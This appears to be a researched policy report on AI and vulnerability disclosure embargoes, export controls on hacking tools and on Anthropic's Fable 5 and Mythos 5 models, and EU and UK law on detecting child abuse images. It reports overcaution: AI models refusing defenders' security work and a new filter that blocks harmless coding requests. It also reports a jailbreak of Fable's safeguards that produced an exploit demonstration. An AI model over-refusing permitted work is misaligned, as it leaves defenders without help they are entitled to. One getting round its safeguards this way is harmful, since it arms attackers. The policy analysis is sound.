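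The 90-day deadline is a compromise between the two. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, made it popular after 2014. The team tells the maker about a flaw and publishes the details after 90 days, even if there is no patch. If the maker releases a patch in time, the team normally waits another 30 days so that users can install it. For flaws that attackers are already using, the maker gets only seven days.

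Linux distributions use shorter periods of secrecy, called embargoes. The private mailing list on which they share reports allows a maximum of 14 days.

Keeping a flaw secret prevents a protective measure, warning users. A hospital that knows about a flaw can switch off the faulty feature or disconnect the machine, even without a patch. Withholding the warning makes sense only if attackers don't know about the flaw either. Himanshu Anand, a security analyst at the internet company Cloudflare, thinks AI has made the assumptions behind the waiting period false, according to The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes*. Those assumptions are that the person who reports a flaw is probably the only one who has found it, that anyone else will take a while to find it, which gives the maker a head start, and that attackers need days or weeks after the patch comes out to work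 out an exploit.

#### Few finders

In April 2026 Anand reported a flaw that let customers of an online shop pay nothing. The company told him he was the eleventh person to report it in six weeks. At that rate, about one person every four days, more than 20 people would find and report the flaw in 90 days. Anand asks how many others found it but did not report it.

This is one flaw in one shop, and it may have been unusually easy to find. But a staff member who handles such reports told him that near-identical reports now arrive in waves within days of someone finding a flaw with an AI tool. That makes sense if many people are giving similar models similar tasks. The company had also left the flaw open through ten earlier reports, so its slowness was as much of a problem as the number of people who found it.

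#### Slow exploitation

Anand also used a language model to help him write a working exploit from the published patches for React, a popular tool for building websites. This took him 30 minutes, when it used to take experienced people days. An amateur might have needed longer, but a professional attacker probably would not. An administrator who installs patches once a month is therefore exposed for most of that month.

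#### Effective secrecy

Within about a week of each other, two flaws in the Linux kernel tested the practice of keeping flaws secret. In late April 2026 a team called Xint Code published one of them, Copy Fail, which it had found with an AI scan that took about an hour. The flaw affected almost every Linux distribution released since 2017. Within days, Iranian attackers were using it to take over servers and flood other sites with traffic.

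A week after that publication, the researcher Hyunwoo Kim disclosed Dirty Frag. He had agreed on a five-day embargo with the distributions so they could prepare patches together. Others independently found and published the same class of flaw within hours. No distribution had a patch ready when the details spread, and Microsoft confirmed within 24 hours that attackers were using the flaw.

Copy Fail shows how quickly AI can find a serious flaw that people had missed for nine years. Dirty Frag is better evidence about secrecy because an embargo failed in that case, but The Decoder does not report that the people who broke the embargo used AI. The publicity around Copy Fail may have led them to look in the right place. Embargoes also failed before AI could find flaws. Researchers planned to reveal Spectre and Meltdown, two flaws in computer processors, on 9 January 2018, but the news came out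 six days early.

### The debate over ending secrecy

Willy Tarreau, a veteran Linux kernel developer, wrote on 29 April 2026 that he had predicted "the death of embargoes" months earlier. He now releases fixes without waiting and leaves unneeded details out of the accompanying notes, so that users are protected before attackers notice. Yves-Alexis Perez, who works on security for Debian, objected that this also hides the fixes from the people who need to pass them on. He wrote that distributions cannot study every change to every project, and that they miss things when nobody warns them. *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (Ruano Rincón, 2026), a contribution to the same public mailing list, quotes both messages.

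Tarreau is right that a patch protects nobody while it sits in a private mailbox. But his method relies on secrecy too, because it publishes the code but hides its purpose. Anand's React experiment suggests that a language model can often work out the purpose from the code. An attacker who has a model check every change would then find these fixes, while a busy administrator who reads only the notes would miss them. Distributions could run the same checks, as Anand recommends, although AI models sometimes refuse security work even when a defender asks for it.

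The case for keeping embargoes is strongest when a patch takes time or has to reach many organisations at once. A rushed patch can break the systems it is meant to protect, and a flaw in a processor may need coordinated changes from chip makers, operating-system developers and cloud companies. Dirty Frag also partly supports embargoes, because the early disclosure left users facing attacks with no patch to install, which embargoes are meant to prevent.

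Whether a flaw is worth keeping secret depends on how many attackers already know about it. Suppose that attackers who found the flaw on their own do 1 unit of damage a day. Publishing it before a patch exists would attract more attackers and raise the damage to 7 units a day, even after some users protected themselves, so secrecy is better. But if AI helps so many attackers find the flaw that they do 8 units of damage a day while it is still officially secret, publishing is better.

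Researchers rarely know which of these situations they are in, so a shorter wait is sensible. If attackers using a secret flaw do 1 unit of damage a day, they do 90 units when the maker takes 90 days to patch it and 10 units when it takes 10 days. Anand wants researchers to press for shorter deadlines rather than publish at once, makers to treat critical flaws as emergencies as soon as they are reported, and administrators to install patches immediately.

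Faster patching is difficult when there are so many flaws. The number of flaws submitted for CVE numbers each year grew by 263% between 2020 and 2025, before most of the growth that people expect from AI, according to Rapid7's *Modernizing Global Vulnerability Standards For The Age Of AI* (2026). Rapid7 sells tools for managing flaws, so it gains from alarm about them, but the US government's database has also fallen behind. Melissa Hathaway, a former White House cyber official, calls for governments, software makers and emergency services to coordinate large-scale patching, and for more investment in automated repair (Schneier 2026, *Vulnerability Disclosure in the Age of AI*, reproduces her abstract). Changing the deadline would not protect old systems that no longer receive patches.

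### What has changed since

Project Zero had already moved towards earlier warnings. In July 2025 it began a trial in which it announces, within a week of reporting a flaw, the maker, the product and the date the deadline expires, but no technical details. Organisations like Debian then know to expect a patch, which partly meets Perez's complaint, and attackers get only a rough idea of where to look.

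In April 2026 the US agency that runs the national database of software flaws acknowledged that it could no longer keep up with all of them and began to focus on the riskiest. Administrators who used the database to decide what to patch first now have less information about the rest.

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act has made one kind of early disclosure compulsory. Since 11 September 2026, makers of connected products have had to report flaws that attackers are actively using. Flack (2026), in *How CISOs Should Navigate a Growing UK-EU Cyber Compliance Squeeze*, flags this date for companies that operate in both Britain and the EU. The maker must send a first warning within 24 hours, whether or not it has a patch. Greg Kroah-Hartman, who maintains the stable releases of the Linux kernel, suggested to Perez that distributions could follow the EU's reports to learn about security fixes. But the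 duty covers only these flaws and serious security incidents, and the reports go to national response teams and the EU's cybersecurity agency, not to a public list. In 2023, while the law was still a proposal, dozens of security experts warned that a government store of unpatched flaws would itself be a target for spies and criminals. The final text lets authorities briefly delay passing a report to their counterparts in other countries when there are good security reasons to do so.

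## Export controls on hacking tools and on AI models

When a researcher in Ohio tells a German company about a flaw in its software, the law may treat the technical information in that report as an export. In 2013 a group of governments agreed on export controls meant to keep surveillance software away from repressive regimes, but the wording was so broad that such a report could have needed a government licence. Correcting it took four years. In June 2026 the US government applied export controls to two AI models that can find and fix software flaws, then withdrew the order after 18 days.

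### How export licensing works

An export control requires anyone who wants to send a controlled item abroad to get a licence first, which the government can refuse. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the system for items with both civilian and military uses. These items include "technology", meaning the information needed to develop, make or use a controlled product.

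US regulations treat the release of controlled technology or source code to a foreign national inside the country as an export to that person's own country, because the person could reproduce the technology there. Lawyers call this a "deemed export". For example, a company that shows a controlled design to a Canadian employee in Ohio has legally exported it to Canada, unless the employee is a permanent resident of the United States.

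BIS usually controls an item by adding it to a public list. It can also tell one company by private letter that a particular export now needs a licence. These "is informed" letters take effect at once, without public consultation (Rozenshtein 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). BIS has used them to block sales of advanced chips to China.

### How a control on spyware reached flaw reports

The Wassenaar Arrangement is a forum in which governments, 41 of them at the time, agree on a list of weapons and related technologies to control. Its decisions are not legally binding, so each government must write them into its own law. In *Wassenaar Export Controls on Surveillance Tools*, Hinck (2018) traces the 2013 expansion of the list to the Arab Spring, which revealed that repressive governments were using Western software to spy on dissidents. Britain and France negotiated the addition of equipment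 for monitoring internet traffic on a very large scale and of technology related to "intrusion software".

The definition covers software designed or modified to avoid monitoring tools or defeat protective measures, if it also either extracts data or changes a program's normal path so that the program follows outside instructions. Spyware fits this definition, and so does a working exploit of the kind that researchers often include in their reports.

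The governments controlled the systems that create, deliver or communicate with intrusion software, and the technology for developing it, but not the software itself. People involved in the negotiations told the legal website Just Security that they wanted to curb the trade in commercial surveillance systems, not the exploits that researchers use. But an explanation of how to build an exploit is technology for developing intrusion software. On one reading, the researcher in Ohio could have sent the finished exploit to Germany freely but would have needed a licence to explain how it worked. The deemed-export rule could also have covered a conversation about it with a Canadian colleague at the next desk.

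The control therefore also covered software flaws and exploits, which export law had not regulated before (Ruohonen and Kimppa, 2019, *Updating the Wassenaar Debate Once Again*). It threatened incident response, the work of stopping an attack and repairing the damage. Defenders in different countries need to exchange details of the attackers' tools within hours, and a licence could arrive after the attack was over. Virus Bulletin's *Vulnerability disclosure and botnet takedown not to be hindered by Wassenaar Arrangement* (2017) gives the example of the tools criminals use to command botnets, networks of hijacked computers. Researchers share those tools to shut the networks down.

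### The 2015 proposal

BIS normally adopts Wassenaar decisions the following year. This time it was worried about the effect on defensive work, so in May 2015 it published a draft for comment, according to Akin Gump's *U.S. Department of Commerce Implements New Export Controls*.

The draft was stricter than the Wassenaar text required. BIS said the draft would require licences for commercial penetration-testing products, which companies use to attack their own systems, and potentially for any exploit that someone sent abroad or showed to a foreign national. The draft also removed the exemptions for widely sold software, which would have covered many security products, and made no exception for research.

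Almost 300 comments arrived. According to the Federal Register's *Information Security Controls* (2021), many commenters thought the control covered more than its drafters intended, placed a heavy licensing burden on legitimate work, and could "cripple legitimate cybersecurity research". Some objectors sold security products and stood to lose money, but digital rights campaigners and independent researchers shared their concerns.

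BIS withdrew the draft. Part of the problem was in the Wassenaar text, so the United States went back to the other members to renegotiate it instead of writing a gentler draft. The text is strongly entrenched because Wassenaar works by consensus, so a single government can block a change. The US delegation failed to get narrower language in December 2016 but succeeded a year later.

### What the 2017 exemption covers

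The members limited the control on software to products specially designed for "command and control" of intrusion software, whereas the old text had also covered products that only communicated with it. They also excluded ordinary software updates. Finally, they added a note saying that the control on technology, in the words of BIS's *EAR ‘cyber rule’ FAQs*, "does not apply to 'vulnerability disclosure' or to 'cyber incident response'".

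Vulnerability disclosure is defined as finding a flaw, reporting it to, or analysing it with, the people responsible for fixing it or coordinating the fix. Cyber incident response is defined as exchanging necessary information about an attack with people who have the same responsibility. The researcher in Ohio can explain her exploit to the German company, but she could not rely on the exemption to sell the explanation to a broker who supplies spies. The exemption is open to anyone, unlike the accreditation that British ministers want to require of researchers, but it depends on the purpose of the exchange and on who receives the information. Governments can still ask for evidence that an exporter has followed the rules.

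BIS put the revised control into US law with a rule that it published in October 2021 and that took effect early in 2022. The rule added a broader permission, License Exception ACE (Authorized Cybersecurity Exports), which also covers tools. Together, they produce roughly these results:

| Recipient | Information for fixing a flaw or stopping an attack | Tools that command intrusion software |
|---|---|---|
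| A company in Germany | No licence | No licence |
| A private hospital in China | No licence | No licence |
| Another private company in China | No licence | No licence for disclosure or incident response; otherwise a licence |
| A government agency in China | No licence | Licence |
| Anyone in an embargoed country such as North Korea | Licence | Licence |

The hospital gets better treatment because BIS favours health providers, banks, insurers and the foreign subsidiaries of US companies. The permission for tools does not apply if the exporter knows, or has reason to know, that someone will use the item on a computer system without its owner's authorisation. Published software and information need no licence.

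Hinck pointed out in 2018 that the definition of intrusion software was still broad, and that a legitimate security tool might have a purpose other than disclosure or incident response. A company that trains foreign defenders, for example, still has to work out whether its lessons release controlled technology.

There is limited evidence that the original wording blocked useful work. It never took effect in the United States, because BIS asked for comments first. Other governments did adopt it, including the EU in 2015, so the clearest signs of harm should come from abroad. For example, Hewlett-Packard withdrew from a phone-hacking contest in Tokyo in 2015 because Japan's version was difficult to comply with. But most of the objections were predictions, and one contest does not show how many flaw reports the control delayed.

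Because the repair took so long, the United States adopted the control more than eight years after agreeing to it in 2013. In the meantime, US companies could sell some surveillance tools abroad without the licence that the 2013 decision would have required, although older controls on encryption and eavesdropping equipment covered others.

### The order of 12 June 2026

On 9 June 2026 the AI company Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same model. Fable went to the general public, with safeguards that block many requests related to hacking. Anthropic gave Mythos, which had fewer safeguards, only to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive work.

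Three days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic an "is informed" letter requiring the company to get a licence before giving any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to either model. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reports that he threatened criminal and civil penalties. Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026).

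The order also applied inside the United States, so blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough. A Canadian student in Chicago counted as a foreign national, and so did many of Anthropic's employees. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic announced that it had to disable both models for every customer. It later explained that it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. Even a check that caught 99% of 10 million foreign users would have let 100,000 through.

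Lutnick may have expected this. Peter Swire, a professor of cybersecurity who advised two Democratic presidents, said in Scientific American's *The U.S. restricted Anthropic's powerful Fable model* that the government's real goal was to stop everyone, including Americans, from using the models. If he is right, the reference to foreign nationals mattered mainly because export law gave Lutnick no direct power over American users.

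### The government's concern about misuse

Lutnick's letter did not explain why the restriction was necessary, but David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, publicly gave the administration's account. He said that a partner both sides trusted, reportedly Amazon, had found a way around Fable's safeguards that enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". By his account, the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and used export controls only after the company refused.

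Anthropic described the same finding as minor. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) confirmed that Amazon's researchers had got Fable to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. But every other model Anthropic tested, including its much weaker Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration.

Katie Moussouris, a security expert who had advised the US delegation in the Wassenaar negotiations, read Amazon's paper at Anthropic's request. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she argues that the researchers had asked for ordinary defensive work, namely repairing faulty code and testing the repair. A test that confirms a repair may have to show how the old code fails, which makes the test close to an exploit. If her description is right, the government misclassified defensive work, much as the 2013 control did.

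The administration had a better argument than the one Sacks made. Anthropic itself says that Mythos 5 finds and exploits flaws better than all but the most skilled people, and Fable runs on the same underlying model. The company also expected that someone would eventually find a universal jailbreak, a bypass that unlocks a wide range of harmful abilities. The government had learned of a narrow jailbreak within three days of the release. An official could worry about the next bypass without thinking this one was catastrophic.

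That concern could justify a pause while experts tested the safeguards. It is less clear that the concern justified cutting off the foreign employees whom Anthropic might have needed to improve the safeguards, as Rozenshtein notes, or singling out one company if other models could do the same things. Four members of the House of Representatives, two from each party, asked Lutnick for the technical evaluations behind his decision and asked whether he had tested other models against the same standard (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026).

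Some observers suspected that the order was a pretext. The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk earlier in the year, after the company refused to let it use the models for surveillance or autonomous warfare, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the new order. But the government also persuaded OpenAI to limit the first release of its GPT-5.6 models that month, so its concern about powerful models extended beyond Anthropic. Hostility to the company may have influenced the government's action without being the reason for it.

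### Whether defenders suffered

On 14 June a group of security leaders published an open letter asking Lutnick and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, to lift the order. SC Media's *100-plus cyber leaders, experts urge feds not to block Fable access* reports that Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, organised the letter. Nearly 150 people eventually signed it, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders*. They argued that the order would slow the people who find and fix flaws while attackers kept using other models. Stamos also feared that the order would have a lasting effect by leading American companies to stop building models that help with defensive research.

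Swire added that the order could hurt Americans by weakening foreign defenders. If hackers brought down large European banks, the damage would spread to the United States. Attackers can also enter American networks through a foreign partner. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) reports that Anthropic offered the EU access to Mythos after weeks of negotiation, and that the EU lost that access days later.

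The signatories know the work well, but their letter and the interviews around it are expert opinion. They give no count of flaws that stayed open or attacks that succeeded because of the order. The most concrete figures predate the order. Mozilla said that an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, had identified 271 flaws that Mozilla then fixed in a single version of its Firefox browser. That shows how useful such a model can be to defenders, but it doesn't measure what they lost in June.

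Anthropic kept its other models available, so defenders lost only what Fable 5 and Mythos 5 could do that other models could not. The company's main argument against the order therefore also weakens the claim that the order harmed defenders. If GPT-5.5 could find the flaws described in Amazon's report, withdrawing Fable protected nobody from those flaws, but defenders could also have used GPT-5.5 to find them. Both the danger and the loss were greatest in the hardest work, where the new models were better than all others. Few defenders could have come to rely on Fable in the three days it was available.

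Even a short interruption could matter. If the order delayed the repair of 271 flaws by 18 days, and attackers had a 0.1% chance of finding each flaw each day, they would find about five during the delay. At 1% a day, they would find about 45. Nobody has established the real rate, or how many repairs the order delayed.

### The partial release and the withdrawal

On 26 June Lutnick allowed certain trusted partners to use Mythos 5 again. His department had reviewed "diversion risks", the danger that the model would end up in the wrong hands, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* reports that the exemption covered organisations he named in an annex and their foreign employees. It also covered Anthropic's own foreign staff. More than 100 US companies and federal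 agencies regained access, according to Bove's *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026).

So the more dangerous version became available again first, while Fable, which had stronger safeguards, stayed unavailable to everyone. That was reasonable if the government trusted a short list of users more than it trusted the safeguards. But the list left out foreign defenders and, presumably, most small organisations, which often have the fewest experts.

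Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day. In his letter he recorded three commitments by Anthropic:

- to look for security risks and address them
- to work with the government on protocols and standards for releasing models
- to tell the government about malicious activity

He reserved the right to bring the licence requirement back if circumstances changed or if Anthropic broke its commitments. The letter contains no criteria for doing so and no right to notice, a hearing or an appeal. Spencer Fane, a law firm, calls it a ceasefire. The firm is not neutral, since it represented Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer that sued over the order. Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* notes that Legion dropped the case once access returned. The lawsuit therefore ended without a ruling on whether the order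 was lawful.

Anthropic also trained a new filter that blocks the reported bypass in more than 99% of cases. The company acknowledges that the filter stops harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, and passes them to an older model. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, Moussouris argues that this hinders defenders' daily work and that other American companies now feel pressure to do the same. Neither she nor Anthropic gives a false-alarm rate. If she is right, the filters could hinder defenders more than the 18 days did, because they remain in place.

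### Whether using a model is an export

Lutnick's order depended on treating access to a model as an export of the model. Someone who types a question into Fable gets an answer but not the model's weights, the numbers needed to run a copy. Between 2009 and 2014, BIS said in three advisory opinions that using software remotely is not an export when no technology or source code is transferred, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its supporters thought existing law did not cover it.

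The government could reply that access gives away more than it seems to, because a rival can ask a model an enormous number of questions and train its own model on the answers, a technique called distillation. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that this is enough to make access an export. The deemed-export rule does not cover the version of a program that a computer runs, even though programmers can also work backwards from that version, with difficulty, to something like the source code.

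Another possible argument is that some answers are controlled technology. If Fable gives a foreign user instructions for building a tool that the export list covers, the answer might need a licence even though access to the model does not. Rozenshtein finds this at least arguable. But the argument would support a restriction on particular answers more easily than one on every answer.

Lutnick's choice of legal provisions was also awkward. One concerns military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia, but he applied it to people from every country. The other allows interim controls on emerging technologies, and the four House members asked whether he had followed its consultation process.

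### An old rule or a new decision

| | 2013 control on intrusion software | June 2026 order |
|---|---|---|
| Who adopted it | 41 governments, by consensus | One US department, by letter to one company |
| Public comment in the US | Almost 300 comments before any rule took effect | None |
| Protection for defensive work at the start | No general exemption | No general exemption |
| Protection added later | For anyone disclosing a flaw or responding to an attack | For named organisations |
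| Time until that change | Four years, and over four more in US law | 14 days |

The publicly known terms of the June order included nothing like the 2017 exemptions. If a hospital had wanted to use Mythos to stop an attack, Anthropic would have needed a licence for any foreign national on the hospital's staff. The existing exemptions probably did not help either, because they remove certain information from particular entries on the export list, whereas Lutnick imposed a separate requirement on the models themselves.

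Copying the 2017 wording into the order would have been difficult. A researcher who reports a flaw sends particular information to a particular recipient, so an official can check afterwards whether that recipient was responsible for fixing the flaw. Anthropic, however, would have had to judge the purpose of each request as it arrived, and an attacker can claim to be repairing his own code. The harm from abuse, e in the earlier calculation, is therefore higher for a model than for a flaw report. Naming trusted organisations lowers it but excludes honest defenders who are not on the list. From the start, Lutnick could at least have exempted Anthropic's own staff and the organisations already using Mythos for defence, as he did two weeks later.

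The 2013 control is an imperfect example of a safety rule that accidentally blocks a safety measure. Researchers were already reporting flaws across borders when the governments adopted it, so its drafters overlooked an existing practice, whereas the drafters of the London Protocol failed to foresee a new one.

The 2026 order fails the test that the rule came first, because the government made a new decision using old powers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* points out that no export control applied to the two models before 12 June. Lutnick's order named them specifically. No outdated rule required the government to accept some loss to defenders in order to prevent misuse. It chose to do so, and critics can fairly say that it chose badly or without enough evidence.

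Old law still shaped the result because officials who wanted to restrict a risky model had export powers, including a deemed-export rule that predates such models, but no process designed for AI. Days earlier, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued that the government should be able to block models that outside assessors find unacceptably dangerous, with protection against arbitrary decisions. In early August the administration reportedly completed a voluntary framework for the most capable models but declined to publish it, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

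## Legal limits on detecting child abuse images in messages and AI models

On 3 April 2026, technology companies in the European Union lost their clear legal permission to look for child abuse images in private messages. A temporary exception to EU privacy law had expired because politicians could not agree on how to extend it. This happened without a government order, unlike the US government's removal of two AI models from defenders that June. In Britain, meanwhile, the law against making abuse images was stopping AI developers from checking whether their models could produce them.

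The arguments are about exceptions to the two laws. Hardly anyone thinks either law is outdated, since people want their messages to stay private and abuse images to be illegal.

### How the confidentiality rule reached messaging apps

The EU's ePrivacy Directive of 2002 forbids others to intercept, store or monitor users' communications without their consent, unless a law authorises it. At first the directive covered phone companies and internet providers, but not messaging apps or webmail. For years, several of these uncovered services compared users' pictures with databases of known abuse images.

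In 2018 the EU adopted a new telecoms code with a wider definition of a communications service. From 21 December 2020 the definition included services that connect people without using phone numbers, such as messaging apps, webmail and internet calls. The directive took its definition from telecoms law, so its confidentiality rule now applied to these services too. It made sense to protect words sent through an app as well as the same words sent by text message. But a company that scans for abuse images is monitoring communications, just as one that snoops for advertisers is, and the directive had no exception for such scanning.

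Whether scanning became illegal is less clear than some campaigners suggest. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds abuse images online and gets them removed, published an article by its chief technology officer headlined "Europe is about to make it illegal to protect children online". However, the IWF's *EU Failure on Child Safety* describes detection without the exception as "not explicitly prohibited". The directive bans monitoring in general terms and never mentions abuse images. On a plain reading the ban covers scanning, but a company could not be sure until a court ruled on it.

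### What the derogation allowed

The European Commission proposed a derogation in September 2020, three months before the wider definition took effect. Lawmakers did not adopt it until July 2021, and companies spent 32 weeks without legal cover. The EU had taken 31 days to suspend its GMO rules for COVID-19 vaccine trials, but few people objected to that, while many objected to scanning messages.

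The derogation let services look for known abuse images, new ones, and patterns suggesting that an adult was grooming a child. They could then remove the material and report it. Scanning was voluntary, but a company that did it had to use the least intrusive technology available and keep errors as low as possible. A person also had to check a suspected new image or case of grooming before the company reported it. The derogation did not cover voice calls, and it left companies free to use end-to-end encryption, which prevents anyone but the sender and the recipient from reading a message.

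In 2024 the EU extended the derogation to April 2026. By the time it expired, companies also had to provide the data from their reports in a machine-readable format, according to Digital Watch's *EU interim ePrivacy derogation for voluntary CSAM detection expires* (2026).

### How it lapsed and came back

Lawmakers meant the derogation to last only until they agreed on a permanent law, which the Commission proposed in May 2022. That proposal would have let authorities order companies to scan private messages, and opponents called it "chat control". National governments argued about it until the end of 2025, when they dropped compulsory scanning and agreed to make the permission for voluntary scanning permanent, as Freshfields' *An Uncertain Path Forward* (2026) recounts. They still had to negotiate with the European Parliament, and the derogation was due to expire in a few months.

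The Commission therefore proposed extending the derogation until 2028, and governments agreed. On 11 March 2026 Parliament voted for an extension only to August 2027, with a narrower scope. Although all three institutions supported some extension that month, Parliament and the governments failed to reach a compromise. On 25 March four commissioners wrote to Parliament to warn that children would be left vulnerable. The next day Parliament voted against prolonging the derogation.

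On the day the derogation expired, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Snapchat reaffirmed that they would keep looking for abuse images voluntarily. *Platforms face EU legal 'gray zone' to continue scanning for child abuse* (Tar, 2026) reported that they were still scanning three weeks later, at a growing risk of legal challenges. Smaller companies with fewer lawyers may have been more cautious. During the earlier gap, Facebook, now part of Meta, switched off some of its detection tools in Europe, while Google and Microsoft carried on.

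After a second reading in Parliament, the EU restored the derogation on 31 July 2026, 118 days after it lapsed. It now runs until 3 April 2028, as the Commission and governments had wanted. The IWF says it still covers new images and grooming, so Parliament seems to have gained little from holding out.

### What the counts of reports show

Campaigners usually cite a figure from the first gap, when reports about EU accounts fell by 58% in 18 weeks. Technology companies send these reports to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, a US body. Freshfields and the IWF give the figure in nearly identical words, so they probably share a source.

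The 58% fall in European reports is good evidence that legal uncertainty can stop detection, but it may mostly reflect one company's decision. In 2020 Facebook made about 20.3 million of the 21.4 million reports that companies sent to the US centre from around the world. If its share of European reports was similar, switching off some of its tools could account for the whole fall.

The IWF rightly points out that fewer reports do not mean less abuse. The drop in reports also doesn't measure how many children the police failed to find. When Facebook examined the material it had reported in October and November 2020, more than 90% was the same as, or very similar to, something already reported, and copies of six videos made up over half. A missing report might have concerned another copy of an old video, or the first picture of a child who was still being abused.

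The IWF gives no count for the 2026 gap, although it updated its account after the gap ended. A fall as large as the first would be surprising, because Meta kept scanning this time. Any comparison would also have to account for encryption, because Meta began encrypting Messenger chats by default in December 2023, which reduced what it could scan regardless of the law. The most useful count would cover the weeks before, during and after the gap, broken down by company, with new images counted separately from copies.

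The IWF also reports that it confirmed abuse material in 312,030 reports in 2025, 7% more than the year before, and that 63% of the webpages it acted on were on servers in the EU. These figures show how large the problem is, but they concern webpages, which companies could search with or without the derogation.

### The privacy case against scanning

Scanning software examines the messages of everyone who uses a service to find a small number of offenders, though almost none of the users are suspected of anything. Opponents call this mass surveillance. The IWF replies that nobody sees a message unless the software flags it. That should reassure people who fear that employees will read their chats, but it does not answer those who object to the inspection itself. The same objection would apply to a post office machine that opened, checked and resealed every letter.

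This objection has some support in EU law. In 2015 the EU's highest court held that a law giving public authorities general access to the content of communications violates the essence of the right to privacy. The derogation applies to companies that choose to scan, not to governments. But those companies pass what they find to the police, and compulsory scanning would have been closer to what the court condemned.

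#### Known images and new ones

The risk of error depends on whether the software is looking for known or new abuse images. To find known images, it computes a digital fingerprint of each picture, called a hash, and compares it with the hashes of confirmed abuse images. To find new ones, an AI system has to estimate whether a picture shows abuse.

Suppose people send a billion pictures a day through a service, and 1,000 of them show abuse: 700 copies of known images and 300 new ones. With made-up but plausible error rates, the results might be:

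| | Matching known images | Searching for new ones |
|---|---|---|
| Abuse images found | 700 of 700 | 240 of 300 |
| Innocent pictures wrongly flagged | 1 in a billion | 1 in 1,000 |
| False alarms each day | 1 | About 1 million |

The search for new images correctly clears 99.9% of innocent pictures, but only about one in 4,200 of the pictures it flags shows abuse. The company could make the system flag only one innocent picture in a million. This would cut false alarms to about 1,000 a day, but the system would also miss more abuse. If it then found 150 of the 300 new images, about one in eight flagged pictures would show abuse.

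False alarms can do lasting damage. In 2021 a father in San Francisco photographed his toddler's swollen genitals for a doctor. Google's software flagged the pictures, and the company closed his account and reported him. The police cleared him, but Google refused to restore the account, The New York Times reported in 2022. Google has people review flagged pictures before reporting them, so the human check that EU law requires will not catch every mistake.

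In 2024 the German federal police received about 205,700 reports from the US centre and judged about 106,400 of them relevant to a crime. Some of the others may have involved material that is illegal in America but legal in Germany, so the software was not necessarily wrong nearly half the time. Still, companies had passed on private material from many people who had apparently broken no German law.

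Giving up the search for new images would prevent most of the errors, but it would miss the images more likely to show a child who is still in danger. Lists of known images also depend on somebody finding each image for the first time, and generative AI keeps producing images that are on no list. The Internet Watch Foundation found more AI-made abuse images in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025 (IWF, 2026).

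#### Misuse and encryption

Another worry is that governments will use scanning for other purposes. Hash matching finds any image on its list, so a government that controlled the list could add a banned political cartoon. The IWF answers that the law limits these tools to detecting child abuse images and that independent bodies oversee them. These protections are real, but they depend on the law, which a later government could change without changing the software.

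Companies cannot scan end-to-end encrypted messages on their servers. The IWF wants apps to check each picture on the user's device before encrypting it, and compares this to checking for malicious software. The check would leave the encryption intact, but the user's own device would inspect their pictures.

In November 2026 Ofcom, Britain's online safety regulator, announced that it had no power to require scanning on people's devices (Martin, 2026, *UK leaves client-side scanning out of new child safety rules*). Its new rules will require large platforms to search for new abuse images, but only in publicly shared material. For encrypted chats, Ofcom's guidance lets platforms judge a whole group by its profile picture, description or coded terms. Ofcom acknowledged that this "may interfere significantly with users' privacy". The rules will take effect in February 2027 if Parliament approves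 them.

#### Searching only on suspicion

Requiring suspicion first would meet much of the privacy objection. Since April 2026, British border officers have been able to scan a traveller's phone or laptop if they have reasonable grounds to suspect it contains abuse images. The scan takes about 15 seconds and looks only for files in a police database. In a trial, officers examined 44 devices with their owners' consent, and 70% yielded useful intelligence, according to the UK government factsheet *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026). Only a third of that intelligence concerned child protection. The officers presumably had reasons for choosing these travellers, so scanning everyone would succeed far less often.

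A messaging company usually has no grounds for suspicion before it scans, and police can't suspect people they have never heard of. Requiring suspicion before scanning would therefore prevent the discovery of many cases that no one yet knew about. Privacy is a strong argument against compulsory scanning and against searching private messages for new images, but a weaker one against voluntary matching of known images on unencrypted services, where false alarms are rare.

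### Why British developers could not test their models

Making an indecent photograph of a child has been a crime in England and Wales since 1978, and since 1994 the offence has covered computer-made images that look like photographs. A developer might test an AI model's safeguards by asking it for such an image. If the safeguards fail, the developer has made an illegal image, so the legal risk is greatest when the test finds a problem.

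The UK government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* (2025), which announced a change in the law, said that developers could not carry out these tests. The Home Office's explanation to Parliament, the *Crime and Policing Bill Supplementary Delegated Powers Memorandum*, was more careful, describing companies as "legally blocked" or facing "significant legal risk". The difference matters because the 1978 law has a defence for people who need to make an image to prevent, detect or investigate crime. A developer could have argued that a safety test qualified, but would have had to prove it in court while facing a deeply shameful criminal charge.

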